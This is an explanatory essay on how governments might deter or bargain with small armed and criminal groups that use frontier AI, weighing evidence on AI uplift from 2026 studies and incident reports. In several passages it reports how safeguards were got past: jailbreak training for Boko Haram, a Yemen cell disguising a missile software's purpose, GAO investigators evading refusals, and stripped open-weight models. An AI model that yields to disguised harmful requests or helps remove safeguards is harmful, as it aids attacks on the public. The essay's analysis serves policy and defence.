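# Deterring and negotiating with small non-state actors that have frontier AI

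## Which groups are meant, and what deterrence and bargaining require

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by making them fear the consequences. Strategists developed the modern theory during the Cold War with governments in mind. A hostile state has cities, an army and an economy that other governments can threaten, and officials they can contact. They can also bargain with it, because its leaders can make promises and outsiders can check whether they keep them. A terrorist cell of a dozen people has no cities and may have no leader known to outsiders. If the cell can use a very capable AI model, it may be able to do more harm than a group its size could before, while still owning almost nothing that a government would normally threaten. This raises the question of what a government could threaten such a group with or offer it.

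Small non-state actors are groups or individuals outside any government, with few members and usually without territory or a public leadership that others can hold to account. They include terrorist cells, criminal gangs, sects and small insurgent units. Most of them have something to lose. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) reviews the research on deterring terrorism that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and contrasts what states and violent groups value. According to Sin, states value territory, political and economic stability, armed forces and influence abroad, while violent groups value popularity, legitimacy, prestige, cohesion, their leaders and a safe haven. Bombing threatens few of the things violent groups value, so Sin gives more attention to non-military pressure, such as information campaigns that damage a group's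 standing with the public it relies on. A cell in hiding that seeks no public following has fewer of the things on Sin's list to lose.

### What it means to have frontier AI

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI available at a given time, which at present mostly means large language models and the systems that developers build around them. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) borrows Michael Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity rather than to a nuclear weapon, because AI supports many other capabilities. She writes about the armed forces of states, but the comparison holds for small groups too. Because AI is so widely used, a government cannot sensibly forbid a group to have it and has to single out particular uses instead. Lonergan likewise expects states to find it easier to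 deter specific uses in specific situations than to deter malicious AI in general.

How a group gets access to a model matters a good deal. Under hosted access, the model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can monitor what users ask, refuse requests and ban accounts. The model itself consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. A group with the weights and enough hardware can run the model itself, so it doesn't depend on a company that can cut it off. Open weights are those the developer has published for anyone to download, though Lonergan notes that developers of "open" models still keep some things back, including details of their training data. Leaked weights are those the developer meant to keep private but someone stole or released without permission.

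### Force, threats and demands

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or stops something directly, and its success depends only on strength. Coercion influences a person's choice by threatening pain that he can still avoid. Schelling uses jail as an example. A state that confines criminals to keep them from committing crimes measures success by how many it has behind bars, while a state that uses the threat of jail to deter crime measures success by how few people it has to imprison.

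Most measures against a small group can serve as both brute force and deterrence. When police arrest a cell before it acts, they use brute force on that cell, but they deter other cells only if those cells hear of the arrest and conclude that the same could happen to them. Sin raises the same issue about targeted killing, asking whether the state wants to weaken the group or send it a message.

Prevention belongs with brute force because it makes an attack impossible, or much harder, whatever the attacker wants. One form is nonproliferation, which means keeping the means of attack out of an actor's hands. For example, a provider that bans a gang's account takes away that access without changing what the gang wants. Prevention does not require communicating with the group or knowing its wishes, so it works on fanatics as well as on groups that weigh gains and losses. Its weakness is that a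 group that still wants to attack will look for another way.

In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling uses his own term, "compellence", for threats meant to make somebody do something, as opposed to threats meant to keep him from starting. The two differ in who has to move first. To deter, a state sets out its threat and waits, if possible forever. To compel, it has to set a deadline and usually has to start hurting the other side and continue until that side gives way, so the state must be able to bear the action for that long. It also has to say how much compliance is enough, because a demand to "go back" leaves open how far, whereas "do nothing" is clear.

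A demand to stop something already under way is closer to compellence than to deterrence. Schelling pointed out that such a demand can be vague even when it sounds absolute, as with demands to stop subversion or support for insurgents, which outsiders can hardly observe or attribute. Ordering a group to delete a model it has already downloaded would have the same defect, because nobody outside the group could check that no copy remained.

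### Punishment and denial

The other half of the vocabulary comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), which tried to combine the two ideas in one theory. Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder's central distinction, that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. Snyder also distinguished two kinds of deterrent threat. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation after the act. Deterrence by denial convinces the adversary that the act will fail or gain him nothing.

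For Snyder, who was thinking of invasions, denial meant an army that could hold the ground, and punishment meant nuclear weapons. Later scholars widened both terms to cover terrorism. Sin's definition of denial includes blocking specific actions, strengthening defences, and resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb an attack and recover quickly. Punishment now includes pursuing individual leaders.

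Some of the Cold War reasoning applies to small non-state actors better than the rest. Yamashita, in a comparison based on Snyder, rates threats of punishment as generally less credible than threats of denial, though the threatened damage is greater. He attributes the low credibility to the target's power to retaliate, which makes a government hesitate. That reason hardly applies to a gang, because a government has little reason to hesitate before arresting its members, although it has to find them first.

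A single case can involve all of these ideas. Suppose that a gang considers locking a hospital's computers and demanding money for the key.

- If the provider of the gang's AI model notices the preparations and bans the account, and the gang has no substitute, that is prevention.
- If the gang leaves the hospital alone because it expects good backups and no payment, denial has deterred it.
- If the members hold back because police caught the last gang that tried, punishment has deterred them.
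- If the gang has already locked the files and the police threaten its members with some penalty unless they hand over the key by Friday, that is compellence.

Snyder acknowledged that there is no absolutely sharp line between punishment and denial, and a long prison sentence for a failed attempt has elements of both.

Deterrence is also judged by different standards in different settings. Nuclear deterrence had to work every time, whereas a policy to deter crime succeeds if it halves the number of burglaries. Scholars of terrorism have tended to use the standard for crime, since no government expects to deter every attack. That standard is reasonable while each attack does limited damage, but a lower rate of attacks is less reassuring the more harm one small group could do with AI.

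### Sorting the groups

Non-state actors have very little in common, and four properties matter most for deterring them. A group with territory has something that a state can damage or seize, and often a population whose suffering its leaders may care about. If the group has identifiable leaders, a state knows whom to threaten and who can accept an offer. If others could satisfy the group's goals, a deal is conceivable. If the group depends on outside support, a government can also press its supporters, who may be easier to find and have more to lose. Sin gives the example of the United States telling Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for what Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement Iran supports, does to American interests.

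The table places five types of actor on these properties. The entries are tendencies, and real groups often depart from them.

| Type of actor | Territory | Identifiable leadership | Goals others could satisfy | Dependence on outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial insurgency | Holds or contests ground | Usually, and often public | Often: autonomy, a share of power | High: arms, money, local people, sometimes a state |
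| Clandestine political cell | None | Hidden, though police may know it | Sometimes: a change of policy, the release of prisoners | Moderate: sympathizers, money, places to hide |
| Profit-seeking criminal gang | None, or a few streets | Often only an alias | Yes: money, lighter sentences | High: buyers, money launderers, officials who look away |
| Apocalyptic sect | At most a compound | Usually a revered founder | Few or none | Low to moderate: members' savings, lawful property |
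| Lone attacker | None | Only the attacker, whom nobody may know beforehand | Varies, and often unclear | Very low |

A group that has one of these properties may lack others. A sect may have a founder with a known address, so a government can easily deliver a message, yet want nothing that a government could grant. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had a public leader and a good deal of property. A gang may hide behind aliases and still want money. Lone attackers are hard to deter or bargain with in nearly every respect, and territorial insurgencies are the most like states.

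AI could change a group's place in the table, most likely in the last column. A cell that gets technical advice from a model may need fewer specialists, which would leave police fewer people to frighten or turn. But if the cell uses a hosted model, it also becomes dependent on the provider. Lonergan makes a related point about states, whose deterrence strategies will depend on the cooperation of private AI firms with their own interests.

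Members of the same group also differ in what they want and what they fear losing. Sin credits the research since 2001 with breaking terrorism down into its parts, from recruitment and finance to the attack itself, and the people who carry them out. No threat may deter a founder who welcomes the end of the world, but one may still deter the member who keeps the accounts, who may have ordinary commitments such as a mortgage.

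The Houthis and Islamic State West Africa Province come up often in this subject, but they are borderline examples of small non-state actors. The Houthis are an armed movement that seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and has since governed much of the country's north-west. Islamic State West Africa Province is an offshoot of Boko Haram that controls territory around Lake Chad and taxes people who live there. Few or no states recognize either as a government. But both have many fighters, named commanders and revenue, all of which an enemy can take away, so much of what deters a state could deter them. Restraining the Houthis by threatening their ports would therefore be weak evidence that a government could restrain a dozen people in a rented flat. A small technical unit inside such an organization may be as hard to find as any cell, but it belongs to a larger group with territory, which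 a government can threaten or bargain with.

### What a threat or an offer needs

A threat can change what a group does only if somebody in the group receives it. Schelling writes that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. For a group, self-control includes a leader's control over the members. The recipient must also know which behaviour will bring the penalty and which will avert it.

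The person being threatened must also believe the threat. Lonergan, who draws her conditions from Schelling, says one way for a state to make itself believed is to send costly signals of its capability and resolve. Small actors sometimes find it easier than governments do to make their threats believable. Schelling cites a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies explosives to London anarchists. The police leave him alone because he carries a bomb in his coat and they believe he would set it off. Schelling observes that a government that has to appear responsible cannot keep up that kind of reputation for long.

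The recipient of a threat must also value what he stands to lose enough to prefer restraint to the attack. A government therefore has to know what he values, which is harder to learn about strangers in hiding than about a foreign ministry. The two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. Schelling reasons that if each side wanted only to hurt the other, they would go on doing so, and neither could coerce the other.

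The condition that governments most easily forget is assurance, which means that the target must expect to be spared if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway. A government that has publicly sworn to destroy a group may struggle to deter it, because the group may conclude that good behaviour will earn it nothing. Sin describes a partial solution that scholars call intrawar deterrence, in which a state keeps fighting a group while trying to deter it from one particular step, such as acquiring chemical or biological weapons. Sin counts only the effort to prevent that step as deterrence, not the fighting itself. For the threat to work, the group must still expect some benefit from holding back.

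Schelling describes diplomacy as the search for outcomes that are ideal for neither side but better for both than some of the alternatives. Later theorists call the set of such outcomes the bargaining range. To bargain, each side has to hear the other's offer, believe it, want what it contains and expect the other to keep to it. Governments that want rebels to surrender have long had to make promises of amnesty or safe passage believable, and the rebels need someone who can speak for all of them.

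## How much AI adds to what a small group can do

Governments have more reason to deter or bargain with a small group the more harm it can do. Whether AI turns such groups into a new kind of problem therefore depends on how much it adds to what they could do anyway, since much of what a chatbot can tell an attacker is also in manuals, in textbooks and on the web. Researchers use the term uplift for the increase in what an actor can achieve with AI over what it could achieve with its other resources. For one group and one task, uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

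uplift = P(success with AI and the group's other resources) − P(success with the other resources alone)

Uplift is the difference between a group's chance of success with a model and its chance with only its other resources, which include search engines, books, online forums and any people it can ask, hire or threaten for help. Showing that a model gives correct instructions for an attack provides some evidence about the group's chance with the model, but none about its chance without it. Uplift also differs between groups that use the same model. Programming help, for example, is much more useful to people who cannot program than to a team of engineers.

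One can measure uplift by how AI changes the time an attack takes, its cost or the number of victims, instead of its probability of success. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that people ran with the company's Claude models. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm these people caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of each operation.

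Uplift can take three forms, which matter differently for deterrence:

- A group does the same thing more cheaply, with fewer people, less money or less time. More groups can then try, and each can afford to fail more often.
- A group does the same thing at larger scale. One success then does more damage, so a government can tolerate fewer of them.
- A group does something that was previously impossible for it. The government may then face a threat it has not prepared for from people it had no reason to watch.

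Whether AI only saves a group money or lets it do something it couldn't do before depends on the group's budget. Suppose a piece of software takes five engineers a year to write, and AI lets one engineer write it in the same time. An army saves four salaries, while a cell that could never have recruited more than one engineer can now build the software too.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI is *God has helped us, and so will AI*, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge. It draws mainly on 57 interviews she held with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria in 2025 and 2026, according to *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, a review of the study in the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times. The interviewees came from both of the group's factions, Islamic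 State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival JAS, and said that fighters had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

By their account, ISWAP learned to use AI from foreign operatives of Islamic State, who began teaching its commanders around 2023. A former mid-ranking commander said these trainers came from Libya, France and Arab countries, and others recalled that they supplied laptops, encrypted software and paid subscriptions. The trainers also taught ways around the models' safeguards. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, one former fighter told Juelich that the trainers "assembled the top people in a room" and demonstrated the tools with a projector.

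The factions then gave the work to dedicated units of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Leaders let only trusted, trained operators use the models and restricted access by rank, which Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes to a wish to keep oversight. iAfrica's *Islamic State Provided ISWAP With Satellite Links and Jailbreaking Training* describes how the operators questioned the models and condensed the answers for field commanders.

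A former ISWAP commander said the group used AI mainly to learn about guns and bombs, improve surveillance, and turn ideas for attacks into workable plans. Others spoke of identifying captured military equipment and reviewing attacks afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Some questions were mundane, such as when commanders asked a model how to get motorcycles across the trenches that the Nigerian army digs around its bases to slow attackers. A former commander said the tools were attractive because "trial and error can kill you," according to Juelich's own article about the research, Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

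Premium Times points out that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence connecting Boko Haram to any of the models, and that outsiders could not verify many of its main claims. Juelich cautions that she cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's operations. She recorded what former members believed, and they may have misremembered or told her what they thought she wanted to hear. They had also left the group before she interviewed them, so they were describing the models of 2023 to early 2026 at the latest.

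Even if every informant was accurate, it would be hard to establish what the fighters could have done without AI. The foreign trainers brought equipment and their own experience along with the AI subscriptions. If ISWAP's attacks improved after 2023, we cannot determine from interviews how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the trainers. Boko Haram's fighters also had internet access and many years of combat experience. The political scientist Alex Thurston, in *Boko Haram Is Boring and Deadly*, explains the insurgency's persistence without relying on AI. He attributes it mainly to manpower and the weakness of the state, and points to everyday means such as motorbikes, light arms and munitions captured from the army.

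The study gives stronger evidence that ISWAP wanted AI than that AI made it more effective. ISWAP had teachers and senior commanders spend time on AI during a war, which suggests that its leaders expected it to be useful. But unlike an independent cell, ISWAP's units had a foreign sponsor to pay for their subscriptions and an army to carry out their plans.

### Weapons software in Yemen and Russia

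A model's provider can see what users typed and what the model returned, which Juelich could not. Anthropic reports that a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in three weapons programmes, for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a missile in several variants, including a hypersonic glide vehicle. Juelich, writing in Homeland Security News Wire, identifies the group behind the cell as the Houthis, but Anthropic did not name it.

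The members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers to develop the software that steers and stabilizes a missile in flight. They ran several copies of Claude at once and divided the work among them as a manager would in a small engineering team. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the members got some through by hiding what the software was for.

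The cell got as far as test-firing a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell returned to Claude for help working out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts it had connected to the cell and passed information to governments and other companies. However, the cell had already built a toolkit for running simulations offline without Claude, which it could still use after the ban.

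AI seems to have saved these actors labour rather than given them expertise they lacked. Anthropic says that in its weapons cases the actors already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. In Yemen, Claude seems to have saved the cell from having to find more programmers, but it did not enable amateurs to build missiles. How much labour it saved is unclear, because Anthropic saw only part of the programme and nobody knows how quickly the cell would have found human programmers or made do with existing software.

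Another of Anthropic's cases involves people who look more like a small independent group. Anthropic judges them to have been a freelance team in Russia. From mid-May 2026, they used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic could not verify their claim to have funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies, and concluded that they were not a state entity. They seem to have had ties to a university with a research centre, so they too probably started with more skill than the average cell.

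### The Government Accountability Office's tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to plan attacks with them. They tested two platforms on a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two on an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that all four produced information that could help an attacker, in less than 12 hours per platform. Each platform at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques.

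GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, GAO's Kevin Walsh says a bomb squad commander told the investigators that the device described to them would detonate. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one plan was set for a date when its target event was not taking place, and others relied on inaccurate maps or did not account for physical barriers. GAO called the plans largely viable but said it had not assessed whether a real attack would succeed.

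These tests provide little evidence about uplift, because GAO had no comparison group of similar investigators doing the same task with only a search engine. Anthropic raised this objection. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Yet GAO's summary says the platforms put together existing information in hours, "rather than weeks or months". The figure of hours comes from the tests, but GAO did not measure how long the work would take without the platforms.

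The investigators' own contribution is also hard to separate. They assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify the source of each detail. A professional investigator probably asks better questions than a young, inexperienced attacker would, but a patient attacker could spend far longer than 12 hours.

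GAO established that the safeguards on four popular products failed against determined users in the spring of 2026. Newer models may do better. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on its later model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers, but GAO's report contains no independent check of that result.

### A laboratory trial and simulated networks

To measure uplift properly, researchers need to compare two similar groups, only one of which has AI. Hong and colleagues published such a trial in biology in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and asked them to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The main endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of those with AI did, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

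By the definition above, the measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, but this does not show that AI made people worse. About four of 77 people succeeded with AI and about five of 76 without it, so one more success in the AI group would have almost eliminated the difference. With so few successes, the trial could rule out a very large effect on novices but not a moderate one. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, which is consistent with a small benefit that was not enough to get people through to the end.

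A more serious limitation is that the participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best measurement in biology is of older models than a group starting today would choose.

Researchers can test a whole cyberattack on computers, without a laboratory or human participants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from finding a way in to stealing protected data. In results published in 2026, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 on the same computing budget. A few weeks later, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations.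 The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

These results measure what a model can do by itself, not uplift. People with no hacking skills have almost no chance of taking over a corporate network with only a search engine, so their uplift is close to the model's own success rate, provided they can get the model to cooperate. The uplift is smaller for an experienced criminal gang, which has a better chance of succeeding without the model. The simulated network was also easier to take over than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

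Evidence from real attacks also suggests that AI adds to what a small group can do, especially in scale. Anthropic reports that a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied login credentials for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. It concluded that higher-risk actors now stand out less for their technical skill than for how well they organize the AI's work.

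Anthropic chose the cases in its threat report because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample. It also could not observe how the same criminals would have done without Claude. But the speed of the crimes and the number of victims are easier to observe in a provider's records than a former fighter's sense of having become more effective. Nearly all the misuse in the report involved Anthropic models less capable than the Mythos class.

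### Incremental gains or new capabilities

Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke think AI gives terrorist groups incremental gains. The evidence on physical attacks mostly fits that view. iAfrica describes Boko Haram, which has fought for fifteen years, as getting incrementally better at what it already does. The Yemen cell had hardware and expertise before it had Claude, and the novices in the laboratory gained little or nothing from AI. If this view is right, governments face the kinds of enemies they already know, working somewhat faster, and can mostly use existing methods against them.

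Juelich argues in Homeland Security News Wire that small gains from AI accumulate until a group can do something new, though she accepts that some of the uses she recorded might look harmless in isolation. Her main example is drones. Former members told her that AI had played an important role in learning to use them as weapons. She also cites Anthropic's own tests, in which models performed some military and intelligence tasks that only a few highly trained experts could do before.

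Suppose an attack requires six steps, and the group has a 70% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all six is about 12%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 85%, the chance of completing the attack rises to about 38%. Modest gains at every step have roughly tripled the group's chance of success, as we would expect from Juelich's argument.

Now suppose that AI helps with only five of the steps, and that the sixth is obtaining a rare material, which the group has a 10% chance of doing with or without AI. The chance of completing the attack still more than doubles, from under 2% to a little over 4%, but it can never exceed 10%, however good the models become at the other five steps. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the answer to the dispute depends on the attack. Incremental gains can accumulate quickly when every step is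 digital or uses things anyone can buy, but when a step requires something scarce, the chance of obtaining it limits how much those gains can add.

On the present evidence, Juelich's case is strongest for cyber attacks, where a model has carried out a long sequence of steps by itself. It is plausible for armed drones, which combine software with cheap parts, but the evidence that AI made the difference comes from the memories of people who had several other sources of help. None of the physical cases shows that AI alone enabled a group to do something it couldn't do before. But the evidence for the incremental view is becoming outdated. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and the average number of steps completed on the institute's simulated network increased almost sixfold in about eighteen months.

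### Which limits remain

Small groups have usually posed little threat because they lack experts and workers and find it hard to get materials, practise, raise money and keep all of this secret. AI affects some of these organizational limits much more than others.

AI helps a small group most by supplying expertise. A member who once had to find a specialist and persuade him to help can now ask a model. The answers may contain errors that the member cannot recognize, as some of the plans in GAO's tests did, so AI is a better substitute for an expert when the user can check its work. AI can also replace workers, at least for tasks done on a computer. The Yemen cell gave Claude the roles of programmer, researcher and reviewer, and the ShinyHunters affiliate left nearly all of an intrusion to AI agents.

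A model can suggest where to buy materials, but somebody still has to go there, pay and carry them away, and a shopkeeper may remember the buyer or report an odd purchase. Walsh says in Cybernews that the AI cannot go down to the store for you, but he expects agents, which act as well as advise, to take over more of the work. An agent that can place an order saves a trip to the shop, but the buyer still has to meet any licence requirement and pass the supplier's checks.

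Practice remains slow for a similar reason. People learn laboratory work and weapons handling partly by doing them, and a model that only exchanges text with someone cannot detect that they are holding an instrument wrongly. The Yemen cell could run its software in simulation as often as it liked, but it had to fire a rocket to find out whether the rocket worked. Such tests use up hardware and take time, and other people can see or hear them. AI can reduce the number of attempts a group needs by helping it understand each failure, which is how the cell used Claude after its test.

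AI makes money less of a limit for groups whose main expense was wages. A subscription costs far less than an engineer, so a gang that lives by fraud or hacking may need very little capital. A group that wants vehicles, explosives or a laboratory can also save on advice, but those savings are small compared with its total costs. Islamic State paid for ISWAP's subscriptions, so ISWAP's AI work depended in part on a sponsor.

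AI can make a group's secrecy easier or harder to keep. It helps by reducing the number of members who can boast, quarrel or talk to the police. If, for illustration, each member has a 2% chance per month of exposing the group, a group of twelve has about a 5% chance of staying hidden for a year, while a group of four has about a 38% chance. Replacing eight helpers with software could therefore matter more to the police than any single piece of advice from a model.

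But AI does not make people careful. One operator in the ShinyHunters cases ran an automated search through 1.8 million mobile apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code, yet still exposed the address of the server he or she was working from. Using a hosted model also leaves a record of the group's activity with the provider. The Yemen cell and the Russian drone team both came to light because Anthropic could examine what its users were doing. A group that runs a model on its own computers leaves no such record.

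## What open and leaked model weights change

When a group has its own copy of a model, a government loses both the record and a company that it could ask or order to act. The group can also carry on after a ban, much as the Yemen cell could with its offline toolkit. The table compares hosted access with possession of the weights on five points.

| | Hosted access | Possession of the weights | What a government or company loses |
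|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use? | The provider, which can keep records | Only the group | Early warning, and evidence of who was responsible |
| Who can refuse a request? | The provider, through the model's training and separate filters | Nobody, once someone has removed the model's safeguards | A way to block one dangerous request and still serve everyone else |
| Who can end the use? | The provider, or a government that gives it an order | Only the group, unless police seize its machines | The ability to cut a group off from a distance |
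| Who can alter the model? | The provider; users can change little | The group, as far as its skill allows | Confidence that the model in use is the one the developer tested |
| Can anyone undo the release? | Yes, by withdrawing the model | No, once others hold copies | The chance to correct a mistake |

An AI company's ability to see what its users do is most valuable before an attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had Claude do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. If the group had run an open model on its own hardware, the victims might still have noticed the intrusions, but no AI company could have seen the work in progress or connected it to an account.

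Refusals usually come from two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and separate software screens what users send and what the model returns. That software runs on the provider's computers, so a downloaded copy of the model comes without it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that anyone with the weights can often reverse the trained refusals too. An international team tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could bypass the protections on all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

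Safeguards on hosted models also fail, as GAO's investigators showed on four popular products. But a provider that learns of a failure can change its filters for every user the same day. The developer of an open model can only fix the next version, and a group can keep using the old one.

A government can sometimes cut off all access to a hosted model. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski say the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. No government could shut off a model already stored on thousands of private computers. Banning a single group from a hosted model is less effective because its members may open new accounts or switch providers, but each move takes time and gives someone another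 chance to notice them.

Developers who publish a model's weights depend heavily on the tests they run beforehand, because others can alter the model and the developers cannot correct a mistaken release by withdrawing it, as they could with a hosted model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that people who hold the weights can add harmful capabilities and remove safe behaviour without the developer's knowledge. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

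Many users of open models rent computers from a company or pay it to run the models for them. These companies can sometimes see what their customers are doing, and they can cut them off. This restores some of the levers in the table, but in a weaker form, because customers can move the same model to another host or run it on their own computers. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article by Adam Hadley in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, argues that these companies should check customers who run models without safeguards on a large scale.

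### Testing models with their safeguards removed

Hadley founded Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In October 2026 it published tests of how AI models respond to requests a terrorist preparing an attack might make. It tested 162 models and ranked 134. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026), a Czech news report, says the sample included 116 standard models, 13 adapted to specialist fields, and 13 open-weight models with altered safeguards.

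The researchers put 627 requests to the models and scored each model out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on more serious subjects. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. About three in five models failed. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 of the 134 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two passed provisionally. Both came from Anthropic, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

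All 13 modified models failed, answering 87 to 92% of the requests on average. Standard models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave usable answers to 1.9% of requests when the user openly claimed to be planning a terrorist attack, and to 16.9% when the user claimed to be doing safety research.

Comparing two versions of one model gives the clearest evidence that removing the safeguards caused the failures. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 before someone removed its safeguards and about 3 afterwards. CBS News reports that unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. A developer can therefore publish a model that refuses almost everything and still have no control over how copies of it behave after release.

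A group doesn't need the skill to modify a model, because others do it and share the results. Tech Against Terrorism found that modified versions of popular open models appear online less than three days after release. In late September 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, hosted more than 29,000 entries that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards. That figure is based on the entries' own descriptions, and many of the entries may be variants of the same few models.

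The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user requested, "not whether a person could act on it," as Tech Against Terrorism says. A model can answer nearly every request and get the answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B was far from the frontier even when it was new, and Hadley notes that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. The fall from 97 to 3 is therefore a very large change in how readily the model complies, but it doesn't measure how much more an attacker could achieve.

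A smaller pilot in July 2026 came closer to measuring uplift. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. It also used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference. GAO's tests lacked this kind of baseline. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. But nobody tried to carry out a task with either set of information.

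Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, except for a self-described Nazi who had removed the safeguards from an open model, given it a persona and sold it as a chatbot for $14.88. The nonprofit's incident tracker lists more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI of any kind provided practical help, but Hadley does not say how many involved open models. There may be few known cases partly because attackers could get answers from hosted models by lying about their purpose, so they did not need modified ones. If providers prevent this, modified models will become more attractive.

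### How far open models are behind

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and late May 2026. A group that uses an open model to escape a provider's supervision therefore gives up much less capability than it would if the lag were several years. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model on Epoch's index, which combines many tests. When Epoch required the open model to have the strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

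Epoch thinks both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the real lag would be a little under eight months.

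Skill at cyberattacks matters more to this subject than average performance. AISI tested this skill in two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed similarly to frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The shorter lags come from 70 brief tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

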